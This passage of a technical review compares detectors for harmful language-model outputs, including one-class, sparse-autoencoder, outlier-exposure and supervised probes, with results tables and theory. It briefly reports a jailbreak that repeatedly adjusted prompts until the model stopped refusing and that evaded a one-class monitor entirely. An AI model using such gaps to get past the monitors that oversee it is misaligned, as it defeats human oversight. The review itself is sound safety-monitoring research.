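where $p_u$ is the density of unsafe text. This rises with the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe text, so it ranks answers in the ideal order even though nobody has labelled a harmful one. The difficulty is that harm is rare. Take the earlier Gaussian model, with 1,000 dimensions and a harmful shift of 3, and fit a simple linear classifier to 100,000 live and 100,000 vetted answers. Its AUROC is 0.97 if 10% of live answers are harmful, 0.67 if 1% are and 0.52 if 0.1% are. Any difference in style between the live and vetted answers would make the results worse.

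### What safe text alone cannot determine

Safe text doesn't determine the reference, so no amount of it can guarantee good detection. In a one-dimensional example, safe texts follow a standard Gaussian, harmful texts follow the same curve centred on either 3 or −3, and the training data contain only safe texts. If the harmful centre is 3, the best rule flags everything above 1.5 and misclassifies 6.7% of an equal mix of safe and harmful texts. If the centre is −3, the same rule misses practically every harmful text and misclassifies 53% of the mix. A cautious designer would flag both tails, but the best such rule misclassifies 9.3% in either case, and unlimited safe text would not bring that down to 6.7%.

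Learning theorists call a detection problem learnable if a detector's error is guaranteed to approach the lowest achievable error as the training data grow, whatever unfamiliar data it meets. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, derives a condition that any learnable problem must satisfy and uses it to prove several impossibility theorems. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) cites an earlier result that error-free detection is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap, and adds that learning can fail even when they never do. In several other cases, learning can be guaranteed if the amount of data required is allowed to depend on the distributions.

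These theorems rule out a universal guarantee, but they don't show that one-class detectors work badly. Fang points out that some conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning in some practical scenarios. In the example above, a single harmful text would usually be enough to show which tail matters.

### How many labelled examples does each approach need?

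A generative detector, such as a dual-density detector, models the density of each class and compares the densities, while a discriminative detector learns to separate the classes directly.

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares naive Bayes, a generative method, with logistic regression, a discriminative one. Naive Bayes models each coordinate separately within each class, and logistic regression is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe. Both produce linear boundaries. With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well, because it finds the best linear boundary, while naive Bayes may find a worse one if its assumptions are wrong. But naive Bayes can get close to its unlimited-data accuracy with a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the number of dimensions, while the standard guarantee for logistic regression requires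 a number proportional to the number of dimensions.

The logarithm comes from estimating each coordinate separately. Suppose every coordinate is a yes-or-no feature, and the designer wants every estimated frequency to be within 0.1 of the true one. With $m$ examples of a class, the chance that one estimate misses by more than 0.1 is at most $2e^{-0.02m}$. Two classes and $D$ features require $2D$ estimates, so the chance that any of them misses is at most $4De^{-0.02m}$. Keeping this below 5% takes about 330 examples per class for 10 features and about 560 for 1,000.

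Accurate estimates don't guarantee accurate predictions, because naive Bayes sums the evidence from every coordinate, and the small errors in the estimates add up too. Ng and Jordan show that the total evidence grows faster than the errors if the label affects a fixed share of the features, but a harm that affects only one direction among many doesn't meet that condition. In the Gaussian model with a shift of 3, even a generative detector given the true covariance needs about $D/3$ examples per class in $D$ dimensions to reach an AUROC of 0.95, or roughly 335 in 1,000 dimensions and 1,030 in 3,072.

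The advantage also disappears if the generative model has to estimate how all the coordinates vary together. A full covariance estimate needs more examples than dimensions, so such a model can't learn much faster than logistic regression, as Ng and Jordan note. The Gaussian mixtures that Zafar and colleagues fitted to privacy leaks had full covariance matrices, so there is little reason to expect them to need fewer examples than a classifier.

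On 15 standard datasets, Ng and Jordan found that naive Bayes tended to do better with few examples, as predicted. Logistic regression caught up or overtook it with more, except on a few datasets that were mostly too small to show the crossover. They did not use regularisation, which keeps a classifier's weights small and often improves logistic regression, so the small-sample advantage of generative methods such as naive Bayes may be smaller in practice.

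### Training with stand-ins for the unknown class

What if the designer has no examples of the real harm? Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training on some other unfamiliar data and relying on the detector to generalise. Outlier exposure adds a second term to whatever loss the model already has. For a classifier that sorts familiar texts into $K$ classes, the total loss is

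$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{familiar}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\,\sim\,\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log f_k(x')\right]$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all the classes. With 20 classes, the loss is 3.0 for an even spread and 7.2 when one class gets 99% and the others share the rest equally. The detector then treats low confidence as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

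Hendrycks and colleagues applied the method to text classifiers, using Wikipedia sentences as the outliers, and to density estimators. For the image model PixelCNN++, the added loss penalises the model unless an outlier's negative log-likelihood exceeds a familiar image's by a set margin. The table shows AUROCs on unfamiliar data absent from the training set, averaged over several test sets except in the last two rows.

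| Detector | Familiar data | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Newsgroup posts | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Text classifier | Questions (TREC) | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| Text classifier | Film reviews (SST) | 0.616 | 0.893 |
| Word-level language model | News text (Penn Treebank) | 0.812 | 0.992 |
| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10, average | 0.658 | 0.837 |
| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10, tested on house numbers | 0.158 | 0.758 |
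| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 |

The house numbers that density models had wrongly scored as typical now mostly score as less typical than the familiar images. The improvement is much smaller at a strict threshold, where catching 95% of the house numbers still meant flagging 87% of the familiar images, down from 99%. The result is also still poor for CIFAR-100, whose images resemble the familiar ones in style. A density estimator trained with this loss no longer estimates density alone, because it is partly trained to separate two collections.

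### How few outliers are enough?

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, trained an ordinary two-class classifier to separate one category of image, such as cars, from random other images. In each test, that category was normal and the remaining categories were anomalies. The random images used in training came from a separate collection that contained none of the anomaly categories.

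In theory this should generalise badly. A standard classifier divides its feature space in two with a flat boundary, so an anomaly far from all the training data can still land on the normal side. Ruff and colleagues therefore also tested a hypersphere classifier, which keeps the normal region compact. It maps each image to a vector $\phi(x)$, uses $\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2$ as the anomaly score and minimises

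$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert^2 - (1-y_i)\log\left(1-e^{-\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}\right)\right]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for normal images and 0 for outliers. The first term pulls normal images towards the centre and the second pushes outliers away. The table compares both with a leading earlier method, GT+, which learns to recognise how someone has rotated or shifted an image and treats uncertainty about this as a sign of an anomaly.

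| Mean AUROC | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| GT+, no outliers | 0.901 | – |
| GT+, with outliers | 0.956 | 0.857 |
| Hypersphere classifier, with outliers | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| Ordinary classifier, with outliers | 0.961 | 0.977 |

These results come from training with large collections of outliers, but the ordinary classifier needed only 64 outliers to beat the earlier methods on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, 128 made it competitive with the best methods that used no outliers. Outliers from a single category could be enough. A network trained to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting images that weren't cars, even with no beavers in the test.

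Ruff and colleagues suggest that each photograph is informative because it contains features at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape. To test this, they blurred the outliers, which removes fine detail. Detection on ImageNet declined quickly, and with enough blur the hypersphere classifier did better than the ordinary one. It also did better on handwritten digits, which have little fine structure, regardless of how many categories of outlier were used in training. With very few outliers, it did better on photographs too.

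Details of training may matter as much as the choice of method. An earlier study reported an AUROC of only 0.561 on ImageNet for a close relative of the ordinary classifier, whereas Ruff and colleagues got 0.975 with their own version. They suspect, but aren't certain, that the gap arose because the earlier study did not balance normal images and outliers in each training batch.

Sixty-four random texts may not be able to replace examples of harm. The anomalies in these tests are whole categories of object, and a random photograph differs from a photograph of a car in many of the same ways as a photograph of a ship does. A random web page differs from a safe legal answer in subject, vocabulary and format, but a leak may share all of these with the safe answer. Ruff and colleagues recommend moving to harder benchmarks, such as one for defects in industrial products, and don't claim that classification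 solves anomaly detection in general.

### Different methods, similar quantities

Several methods have similar scores, possibly because they are fundamentally equivalent. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what each method would compute with unlimited data and perfect training. Let $P(\text{in} \mid x)$ be the probability that $x$ is familiar rather than one of the training outliers.

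| Method | Ideal score for familiarity |
|---|---|
| Density of familiar data | Same ranking as $P(\text{in} \mid x)$ with uniform noise as the outliers |
| Ratio of familiar to outlier density | Same ranking as $P(\text{in} \mid x)$ |
| Classifier with an extra class for outliers | $P(\text{in} \mid x)$ |
| Energy-based detection, which trains a classifier's outputs to have low "energy" on familiar data | Same ranking as $P(\text{in} \mid x)$ |
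| Outlier exposure with $K$ familiar classes | $P(\text{in} \mid x)\left[\max_k P(k \mid x, \text{in}) - \frac{1}{K}\right] + \frac{1}{K}$ |

The first row is the equivalence that Steinwart and colleagues proved, and it may explain why plain density does badly on images. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that a classifier trained to tell photographs of certain objects from uniform noise learns little about photographs of other objects.

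Outlier exposure is the exception in the table because its score also depends on how confidently the model can classify the input. Suppose the law firm sorts safe answers into four areas of law. An answer about the tax consequences of divorce has a 90% probability of being familiar but is equally likely to belong to family law or tax law. Another answer clearly belongs to family law but has only a 60% probability of being familiar. Their outlier-exposure scores are 0.475 and 0.70, so the detector treats the divorce answer as more suspicious, whereas $P(\text{in} \mid x)$ alone would make the other answer more suspicious. If the training outliers are the same kind as those in deployment, $P(\text{in} \mid x)$ alone is optimal, and including the classifier's confidence can only make detection worse. If they are a different kind, information about the classes can make the score less dependent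 on the designer's choice of outliers.

These equivalences hold only in the limit, and Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that real models may approach it extremely slowly. But in their experiments, the methods that used labelled familiar data and outliers performed similarly when trained the same way. The choice of outliers therefore probably matters more than the choice among these methods.

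### When stand-ins mislead

The Gaussian model shows how closely the stand-ins need to match the real harm. Let them differ from safe text by a shift in one direction while real harmful texts differ by a shift of 3 in another, with an angle $\theta$ between the two. The best classifier for the training data scores texts along the stand-ins' direction, and its AUROC on the real harm is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

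| $\cos\theta$ | AUROC on the real harm |
|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.14 |

In 1,000 dimensions, a one-class detector that uses the exact distribution of safe text scores 0.56, so the classifier does better whenever the cosine exceeds about 0.07. A loosely related stand-in meets this threshold, but fewer than 2% of random directions do. In 10 dimensions, the one-class detector scores 0.85, and the cosine has to be at least 0.49 for the classifier to do better. Stand-ins that differ from safe text in partly the opposite direction to the harm are worse than none, because the classifier then usually ranks a harmful text as safer than a safe one.

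How much outlier examples help depends on which ones are chosen. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. The variety of outliers also matters. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, performance rose as the number of outlier categories grew from 10 to 30, then levelled off. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar data and CIFAR-10 supplied the outliers, the ten outlier categories barely helped.

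A network can learn to separate outlier text from familiar text by easy cues such as formatting. To prevent this, Hendrycks and colleagues preprocessed the outlier text to look more like the familiar text, and detection improved significantly. Zafar and colleagues' privacy data had the same problem, a style confound, which they addressed by adding safe texts that resemble leaks. However, when Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight in training, detection improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse on crude ones such as noise.

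Training on generated outliers has had mixed results. With an image generator trained to produce examples near a classifier's decision boundary, the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.881 to 0.896, and the share of familiar images wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers rose from 32% to 37%. Further training on real, varied images raised the AUROC to 0.972 and cut that share to 12%. However, the generator dates from 2018, and current language models write far more convincing text.

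*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) applies synthetic outliers to text, including toxic comments and harmful responses from language models. Its three-way classifier matches or exceeds the baselines' accuracy on familiar text for nearly all the pairs of datasets, so the extra class does little damage to the original task. However, this accuracy doesn't measure how well the model detects unfamiliar text. The toxic comments are labelled and part of the familiar data, so the synthetic outliers represent text outside the task, not an unknown kind of harm. The toxicity task is also easier than it would be in deployment, because comments with a toxicity score of zero count as acceptable and those above 0.6 as toxic, which leaves out the doubtful cases in between.

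### Features that help with one kind of outlier and hurt with another

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model only to sort familiar data does not require it to learn what distinguishes unfamiliar data. A network trained on cats, aeroplanes and trucks can sort them without features that separate cats from dogs. The researchers tried to detect dogs using the Mahalanobis distance on such a network's features and got an AUROC of 0.537.

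Li and colleagues then measured how much of the error comes from the features and how much from the distance. Using four networks trained on ImageNet photographs, they fitted a linear classifier to the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images and tested it on new ones. This "oracle" is a linear probe with labels for both classes. It still made errors on the hardest unfamiliar images, which they treat as irreducible for any method that uses those features. That claim is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better, but the oracle's performance is a reasonable estimate of how well the features can separate the two classes.

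Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues applied PCA to familiar and unfamiliar images together and kept the number of components that worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average and closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the two vision transformers tested. The improvement is consistent with the dilution that the Gaussian model predicts.

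However, the best components depended on the outliers. For one transformer, the 32 components chosen with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of unfamiliar categories, improved detection of that set but significantly worsened detection of photographs of textures and wildlife photographs from iNaturalist.

Li and colleagues conclude that outlier exposure, larger models and more data don't fix the underlying mismatch. This is consistent with the large gains that Hendrycks and colleagues measured, because a method can improve average results on a benchmark without reliably detecting new kinds of outlier. The criticism doesn't apply to a classifier trained on labelled examples of the harm it will face, such as the oracle, until that harm changes. The directions that separated the old harm from safe text may not separate the new harm.

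## How large is the gap when both kinds of detector see the same outputs?

On five of the six language models that Chen and colleagues tested, a supervised linear probe had an AUROC of 0.972 to 0.993, and the best one-class detector had an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.942. The gap was much wider when each detector was allowed to flag only 5% of safe items. The probe then caught 90% to 96% of the harmful items, and the best one-class detector caught 46% to 73%. Zafar and colleagues also compared several kinds of detector on their privacy data and preferred their pair of one-class models, but it isn't clear from their figures which kind is more accurate.

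### Six models and three kinds of harm

The six models have between 1.5 billion and 26 billion parameters. For each one, Chen and colleagues took the last-token activations from one layer in the middle or later part of the network. Every detector scored the same responses.

The safe set contains about 206,000 examples per model. It includes maths problems, programming tasks, exam questions and general instructions, along with the safe parts of the harm benchmarks and the model's refusals of attacks. The detectors were trained on 80% of it, and the rest was used for testing. The harmful test set contains about 314,000 examples per model in three categories: requests for harmful content (BeaverTails), toxic and hateful language (ToxiGen) and adversarial attacks (HarmBench). The figures below are averages over the three categories.

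| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best one-class | Harmful items caught at 5% FPR, probe | Harmful items caught at 5% FPR, best one-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 96.4% | 69.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 90.5% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.942 | 95.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.925 | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.904 | 94.2% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.794 | 87.6% | 35.9% |

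Among the one-class methods, a Gaussian mixture had the highest AUROC on Qwen3 and GPT-oss, and variants of Chen and colleagues' new method had the highest on the other four models. Two older methods that train a neural network to pull safe examples towards one or more centres did much worse. One of them, Deep SVDD, fell below chance on three models.

Chen and colleagues attribute the low one-class scores on Qwen2 to the quality of the small model's representation. But the probe had an AUROC of 0.982 on that model, so the model's activations contain the information that separates harmful responses from safe ones. The one-class scores don't capture it, as in the earlier Gaussian calculation, where many irrelevant directions hid a small shift.

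### Why the gap widens at a strict threshold

The AUROC gap is smallest on LLaMA3, at 0.035, but among the five larger models, LLaMA3 has the largest gap in the share of harmful items missed at a 5% false-positive rate. At that rate, the one-class detector missed 54% of harmful items and the probe missed 9.5%. If safe and harmful scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the one-class detector's AUROC of 0.937 would correspond to catching about 70% of harmful items. It caught 46%, so some safe items must have had unusually high scores.

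The safe items that the one-class detector flags are mostly in a few clusters. The detector sorts responses into 100 clusters, measures each response's distance from the centre of its cluster, and flags those beyond a threshold that is the same for every cluster. Among the 98 LLaMA3 clusters with at least ten safe examples, it flagged no safe items in 71 and more than half of the safe items in 7. These 7 clusters account for most of the 5% of safe items that the detector is allowed to flag, which raises the threshold for all the others.

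A detector that ranks outputs well also gives little protection at a fixed threshold if an attacker can keep trying. Chen and colleagues ran an attack that adjusts its prompt until the model stops refusing. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to LLaMA3, and the one-class detector flagged none of them, although the attack was not designed to lower the anomaly score. They did not run the probe in this test, so the result doesn't show whether a supervised detector would have done better.

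### How fair is the comparison?

The one-class figures are probably too favourable, because Chen and colleagues chose the settings by AUROC, which requires harmful examples. An operator with only safe text would have no direct way to tell which settings work well, and the choice can change the results greatly. On Ministral, one version of their method scored 0.914 with 50 clusters but 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. On Qwen3, keeping 50 features instead of 200 reduced the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.378.

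They did not tune the layer this way, but the choice matters just as much. On LLaMA3, the AUROC for adversarial attacks was 0.956 at layer 25, the layer used in the main results, and 0.799 at layer 24.

The probe has an advantage of its own, because its inputs are the sparse features described below, whereas the Gaussian mixture and several other one-class methods work on the raw activations. On LLaMA3, at a 5% false-positive rate, a linear probe caught 90.5% of harmful items from sparse features and 74.8% from raw activations. The raw activations still contain the information needed to do as well, since a two-layer network trained on them caught 91.3%. Even the linear probe on raw activations caught far more than the best one-class detector, which caught 45.7%.

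Both kinds of detector probably had an easier task than they would in deployment, because much of the safe set is maths, code and exam questions, which differ from toxic text in subject as well as harmfulness. A test with more safe text on sensitive subjects would be harder for both, but these results don't show which kind's performance would drop more.

### How the sparse-feature method works

An activation vector combines many concepts, and each of its numbers contributes to several of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to separate the concepts. It converts the activation vector $a$, which has between 1,536 and 4,096 numbers in these models, into 16,384 features $z$, then reconstructs the original from them. Training minimises

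$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second pushes most features to zero. On LLaMA3, an average of 66 features are active for any one response.

Chen and colleagues train the autoencoder on safe responses only. Their simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, then works as follows:

1. Convert every safe response into sparse features.
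2. Group the responses into 50 to 200 clusters with K-means, which places each response with the nearest cluster centre.
3. Count how often each feature is active across all safe responses, and keep only the most frequent ones. The number kept ranges from 25 to 400, depending on the model.
4. Assign each new response to the cluster with the nearest centre $\mu_c$.
5. Add up the differences between the response and that centre over the set $M$ of kept features:

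$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in M} |z_j - \mu_{c,j}|$$

Suppose the detector keeps three features and the cluster centre has the values 4, 2 and 0. A response with the values 4, 5 and 1 gets a score of 0 + 3 + 1 = 4. Activity on any other feature doesn't affect the score.

The second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate set of features for each cluster, choosing those that best reconstruct the cluster's safe activations. On four of the six models, it also makes small adjustments to the autoencoder for each cluster. Its score is the reconstruction error, on the assumption that an autoencoder specialised in safe responses will reconstruct harmful ones poorly.

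The two detectors had almost the same average AUROC on the five larger models, at 0.904 and 0.909.

### Does local structure explain the results?

Both detectors rely on the idea that similar safe responses use mostly the same few features, so a detector can ignore the thousands of others. Chen and colleagues call this local sparsity, and they measured it by counting the principal components needed to account for 90% of the variance in safe responses.

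| Components for 90% of the variance | All 16,384 features | Features kept by FreqMask-KM | Within one cluster (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B | 72 | 51 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43 | 41 | 20 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 78 | 18 | 17.5 |

The within-cluster medians for Qwen2 and Ministral were 36 and 40.5, far below 16,384, which helps explain why one-class detection works at all in such a large space. But most of the reduction comes from the uneven spread of variance, not from the clusters. Before any clustering or selection, 43 to 78 components were enough for these three models.

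The measure also does not show whether harmful responses differ from safe ones along those components. The difference could lie in the remaining 10% of the variance, as the image experiments with low-variance directions suggest.

Chen and colleagues conclude that any successful detector must exploit local sparsity, whether by design or implicitly. Their own comparisons give this only partial support. Mean AUROCs over the five larger models were:

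| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on raw activations | 0.893 |
| Gaussian mixture on raw activations | 0.903 |
| FreqMask-KM, same features for every cluster | 0.904 |
| FreqMask-KM, most frequent features within each cluster | 0.790 |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.909 |

The Mahalanobis distance uses a single Gaussian, without clusters, sparse features or feature selection, yet its AUROC is within 0.016 of the best method's. Choosing the most frequent features separately for each cluster lowered the AUROC by 0.114, although it should exploit local structure most directly. Feature selection clearly helped on the two largest models, raising the AUROC by 0.119 for GPT-oss and 0.090 for Gemma. On the other four, it changed the AUROC by at most 0.014.

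Harmful responses also activated almost the same features as safe ones. For each cluster, Chen and colleagues listed the kept features active in most safe responses and those active in most harmful responses. The median overlap between the two lists was at least 94% on every model. The harmful responses differed mainly in how strongly those features were active, so a detector that checked only for unfamiliar features would miss most harmful responses.

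### What the theorem covers

Chen and colleagues prove that FreqMask-KM can learn its description of safe text from a limited number of examples. They compare the fitted detector $\hat{f}$ with $f^*$, the version that unlimited safe text would produce. The theorem limits how often the two disagree about a new safe response:

$$P_{\text{safe}}\!\left(\hat{f} \neq f^*\right) \le \eta + L\,\varepsilon$$

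Here $\eta$ is the chance that the two versions assign the response to different clusters, $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in the cluster centres, and $L$ measures how many safe responses score close to the threshold. Suppose there are $K$ clusters of similar size, $n$ safe examples and at most $m$ kept features that vary within a cluster. Then the part of $\varepsilon$ due to limited data is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{Km/n}$. The total number of features affects only the selection step, and only through its logarithm.

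Even so, selecting the right features can take a lot of data. The guarantee requires

$$n \ge \frac{8}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{4d}{\delta}$$

where $d$ is the total number of features, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $\gamma$ is the difference in frequency between the least common feature kept and the most common one dropped. With 165,000 training examples, 16,384 features and $\delta = 0.05$, this difference has to be at least 2.6 percentage points. If it were only 1 point, the guarantee would need more than a million examples.

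The proof also assumes that the autoencoder and the detector were trained on different data, but in the experiments they were not. The bound includes clustering errors, and the proof does not show that these errors shrink.

Most importantly, the theorem covers only safe text. It limits estimation error, but $f^*$ is itself a one-class detector, and such a detector can miss harmful text even when estimated perfectly, as in the earlier Gaussian model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that local sparsity alone can't show whether the detector separates safe from unsafe inputs.

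### What happens when safe users change the subject?

Chen and colleagues added two safe datasets to the test to measure how often their detectors flag safe text on unfamiliar subjects. The task in one, HellaSwag, is to give plausible endings to descriptions of everyday events, and the other contains ordinary requests for help. FreqMask-KM flagged between 12% and 92% of these texts, depending on the model, at a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text. Its AUROC on the combined test fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, and was below chance on three models.

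The new safe texts can't account for all of the decline, because the share of harmful items caught also fell, from 42.9% to 0.0% on Qwen3, and the threshold depended only on familiar safe text. The first test averaged the three harm categories and the second pooled them, which gives the largest category more weight, but this difference seems unlikely to explain a drop to zero.

The repair uses a small set of labelled examples to rescale the scores in each cluster. For a response in cluster $c$, the new score is

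$$g(x) = a_c\,s(x) + b_c$$

A logistic regression fits $a_c$ and $b_c$ to the labelled examples in that cluster. If the cluster has few or no labelled examples, the regression pulls $a_c$ and $b_c$ towards values fitted to all clusters together. The coefficient $a_c$ can be negative, which reverses the ranking. This is useful in some clusters for every model, because the harmful responses in those clusters lie closer to the centre than the safe ones.

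The results were much better with labels for 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new safe ones. The table gives the range over the six models.

| | FreqMask-KM, before | FreqMask-KM, after | LearnedMask-LoRA, after | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.265–0.750 | 0.962–0.986 | 0.976–0.990 | 0.953–0.981 |
| New safe texts flagged | 12–92% | 0.2–4.1% | 0.0–0.7% | 1.7–7.0% |
| Harmful items caught | 0–30% | 68–98% | 84–98% | 80–95% |

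LearnedMask-LoRA had a higher AUROC than the probe on all six models after this correction. This strongly supports building on a model of safe text, but the corrected detector is no longer one-class. One per cent of the harmful set is about 3,100 labelled examples, enough for an operator to train a classifier directly. A much smaller set still helped FreqMask-KM, which reached an AUROC of 0.730 to 0.892 with around ten labelled examples of each kind.

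The correction works so well partly because the groups fall into different clusters. Half of the harmful responses fell into two to nine clusters, half of the new safe ones fell into one to three, and these two sets of clusters never overlapped. The detector can therefore learn from the labelled examples which clusters are likely to be safe, almost regardless of a response's distance from the centre. But the labelled examples came from the same two safe datasets as the test, and responses on a third unfamiliar subject could fall into a cluster that the correction associates with harm.

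### A classifier and a judge for privacy leaks

Zafar and colleagues compared their repaired dual-density detector, which uses one-class SVMs, with two alternatives. The first is a small neural network classifier trained with cross-entropy on the same embeddings from frozen encoders. The second is a language-model judge, Qwen2.5-14B, prompted with a definition of identifying details and six labelled examples. The table shows the results on the borderline-safe test, where safe answers imitate the style of leaks.

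| Domain | Detector | Borderline-safe texts sent to human review | AUROC, leaving out reviewed texts | Safe texts flagged, leaving out reviewed texts | Safe texts flagged when the detector decides every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Dual-density detector | 10.7% | 0.97 | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Medicine | Frozen-encoder classifier | 85.0% | 1.00 | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| Medicine | Language-model judge | None | 0.92 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
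| Finance | Dual-density detector | 3.5% | 0.96 | 36.0% | 35.1% |
| Finance | Frozen-encoder classifier | 72.8% | 1.00 | 5.5% | 47.1% |
| Finance | Language-model judge | None | 0.94 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Law | Dual-density detector | 3.7% | 0.93 | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| Law | Frozen-encoder classifier | 69.7% | 0.99 | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Law | Language-model judge | None | 0.93 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

The classifier has the highest AUROC in every domain, but Zafar and colleagues still prefer the dual-density detector because the classifier either sends most borderline texts to a human or, when it has to decide every case, flags many more safe ones. They say no operating point lets the classifier decide most borderline cases at a false-positive rate comparable to the dual-density detector's.

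This is not really a contest between one-class and discriminative detection, since the dual-density detector also uses labels for both classes.

The AUROCs don't show which detector is better, because they cover different texts. The classifier's AUROC covers only 150 to 303 of the 1,000 borderline-safe texts in each domain, while the dual-density detector's covers 893 to 965. The texts the classifier abstained on are presumably the hardest, so its near-perfect AUROC is weak evidence of how well it would rank the full set.

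The false-positive rates have a different problem. They were measured at each detector's default threshold, and the comparison doesn't include the share of leaks the classifier catches at its threshold. In finance, moving the dual-density detector's threshold to catch 90% of leaks cut its false-positive rate by more than two-thirds. The classifier's 47.1% might fall as sharply if its threshold were moved too.

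The published figures make it possible to see what one such change would do. The classifier sends a text to review when its estimated probability of a leak falls in an uncertain band around 0.5. Its decisions on 1,000 borderline-safe texts per domain work out roughly as follows:

| Classifier's decision | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, above the band | 4 | 15 | 38 |
| Sent to review, within the band | 850 | 728 | 697 |
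| Passed, below the band | 146 | 257 | 265 |

If the operator raised the threshold to the top of the band and sent nothing to review, the classifier would flag 0.4% of borderline-safe texts in medicine, 1.5% in finance and 3.8% in law. The dual-density detector has a higher rate in all three fields when it also decides every case, and in finance its rate is more than twenty times as high.

Any leaks within the band would now pass. Zafar and colleagues describe the classifier's probabilities as clustering near 0 or 1 when it is confident. If most leaks score near 1, the classifier would miss few of them and would be the better detector. The preference for the dual-density detector could be right if many leaks fall in the band. Until that share is known, the claim that the classifier has no workable operating point is unproven.

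The judge did surprisingly well for a model with only six examples. Its AUROC, which covers every text, is close to the dual-density detector's, especially in law. It takes about a second per answer, compared with five milliseconds for the trained detectors, and at the listed prices it costs about 1,000 times as much. The delay and cost may well rule it out for checking every answer.

Zafar and colleagues also object that the judge gives only a handful of distinct scores, so an operator can't set a chosen false-positive rate. This is partly because of how they read the judge's output. The probability of an "unsafe" verdict would give a continuous score, as with guard models.

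### Is there a ceiling on density methods?

Zafar and colleagues hypothesise that the repaired detector's remaining errors on borderline-safe text reflect a fundamental limit of density estimators. They argue that these estimators don't directly optimise the separation between classes, and that the style of the text, which shapes most of both densities, has more dimensions than the signal of a leak.

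In the earlier Gaussian model, a dual-density detector with exact densities had no such ceiling, but estimation errors lowered its AUROC. The hypothesis is therefore plausible as a claim about estimation from limited data, but less plausible as a claim about the paradigm itself.

The frozen embeddings could also limit performance if they blur the difference between an identifiable client and an anonymous case. Zafar and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a whole encoder on the safe and unsafe labels and expect this to narrow the gap, particularly in finance, but they did not test it.

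That experiment alone wouldn't confirm their hypothesis, because fine-tuning changes both the training objective and the representation. The classifier on frozen embeddings changes only the objective. If it beat the dual-density detector on all 1,000 texts at the same true-positive rate, density estimation would be the likely problem. If the two tied and the fine-tuned encoder beat both, the embeddings would be the likely problem. The team has already trained the classifier, so comparing it with the dual-density detector only requires scoring every text and matching the thresholds.

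A fine-tuned classifier needs no labels once it is running, so their other worry, that fine-tuning would rule out deployment without labels, does not hold.

### Does fine-tuning beat a classifier on frozen features?

Evidence from other kinds of harm is mixed. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a six-layer network on the final-layer activations of a frozen LLaMA-3.1-8B. They compared it with published results for guard models, most of which have about seven or eight billion parameters. The network adds only 12.6 million parameters, but it needs LLaMA's activations. The figures are F1 scores in per cent.

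| Detector | BeaverTails | AEGIS 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Network on frozen activations | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| BeaverDam | 89.9 | – |
| MD-Judge | 86.7 | – |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 81.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | 77.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 71.8 | 76.8 |
| Aegis-Guard | 74.7 | – |

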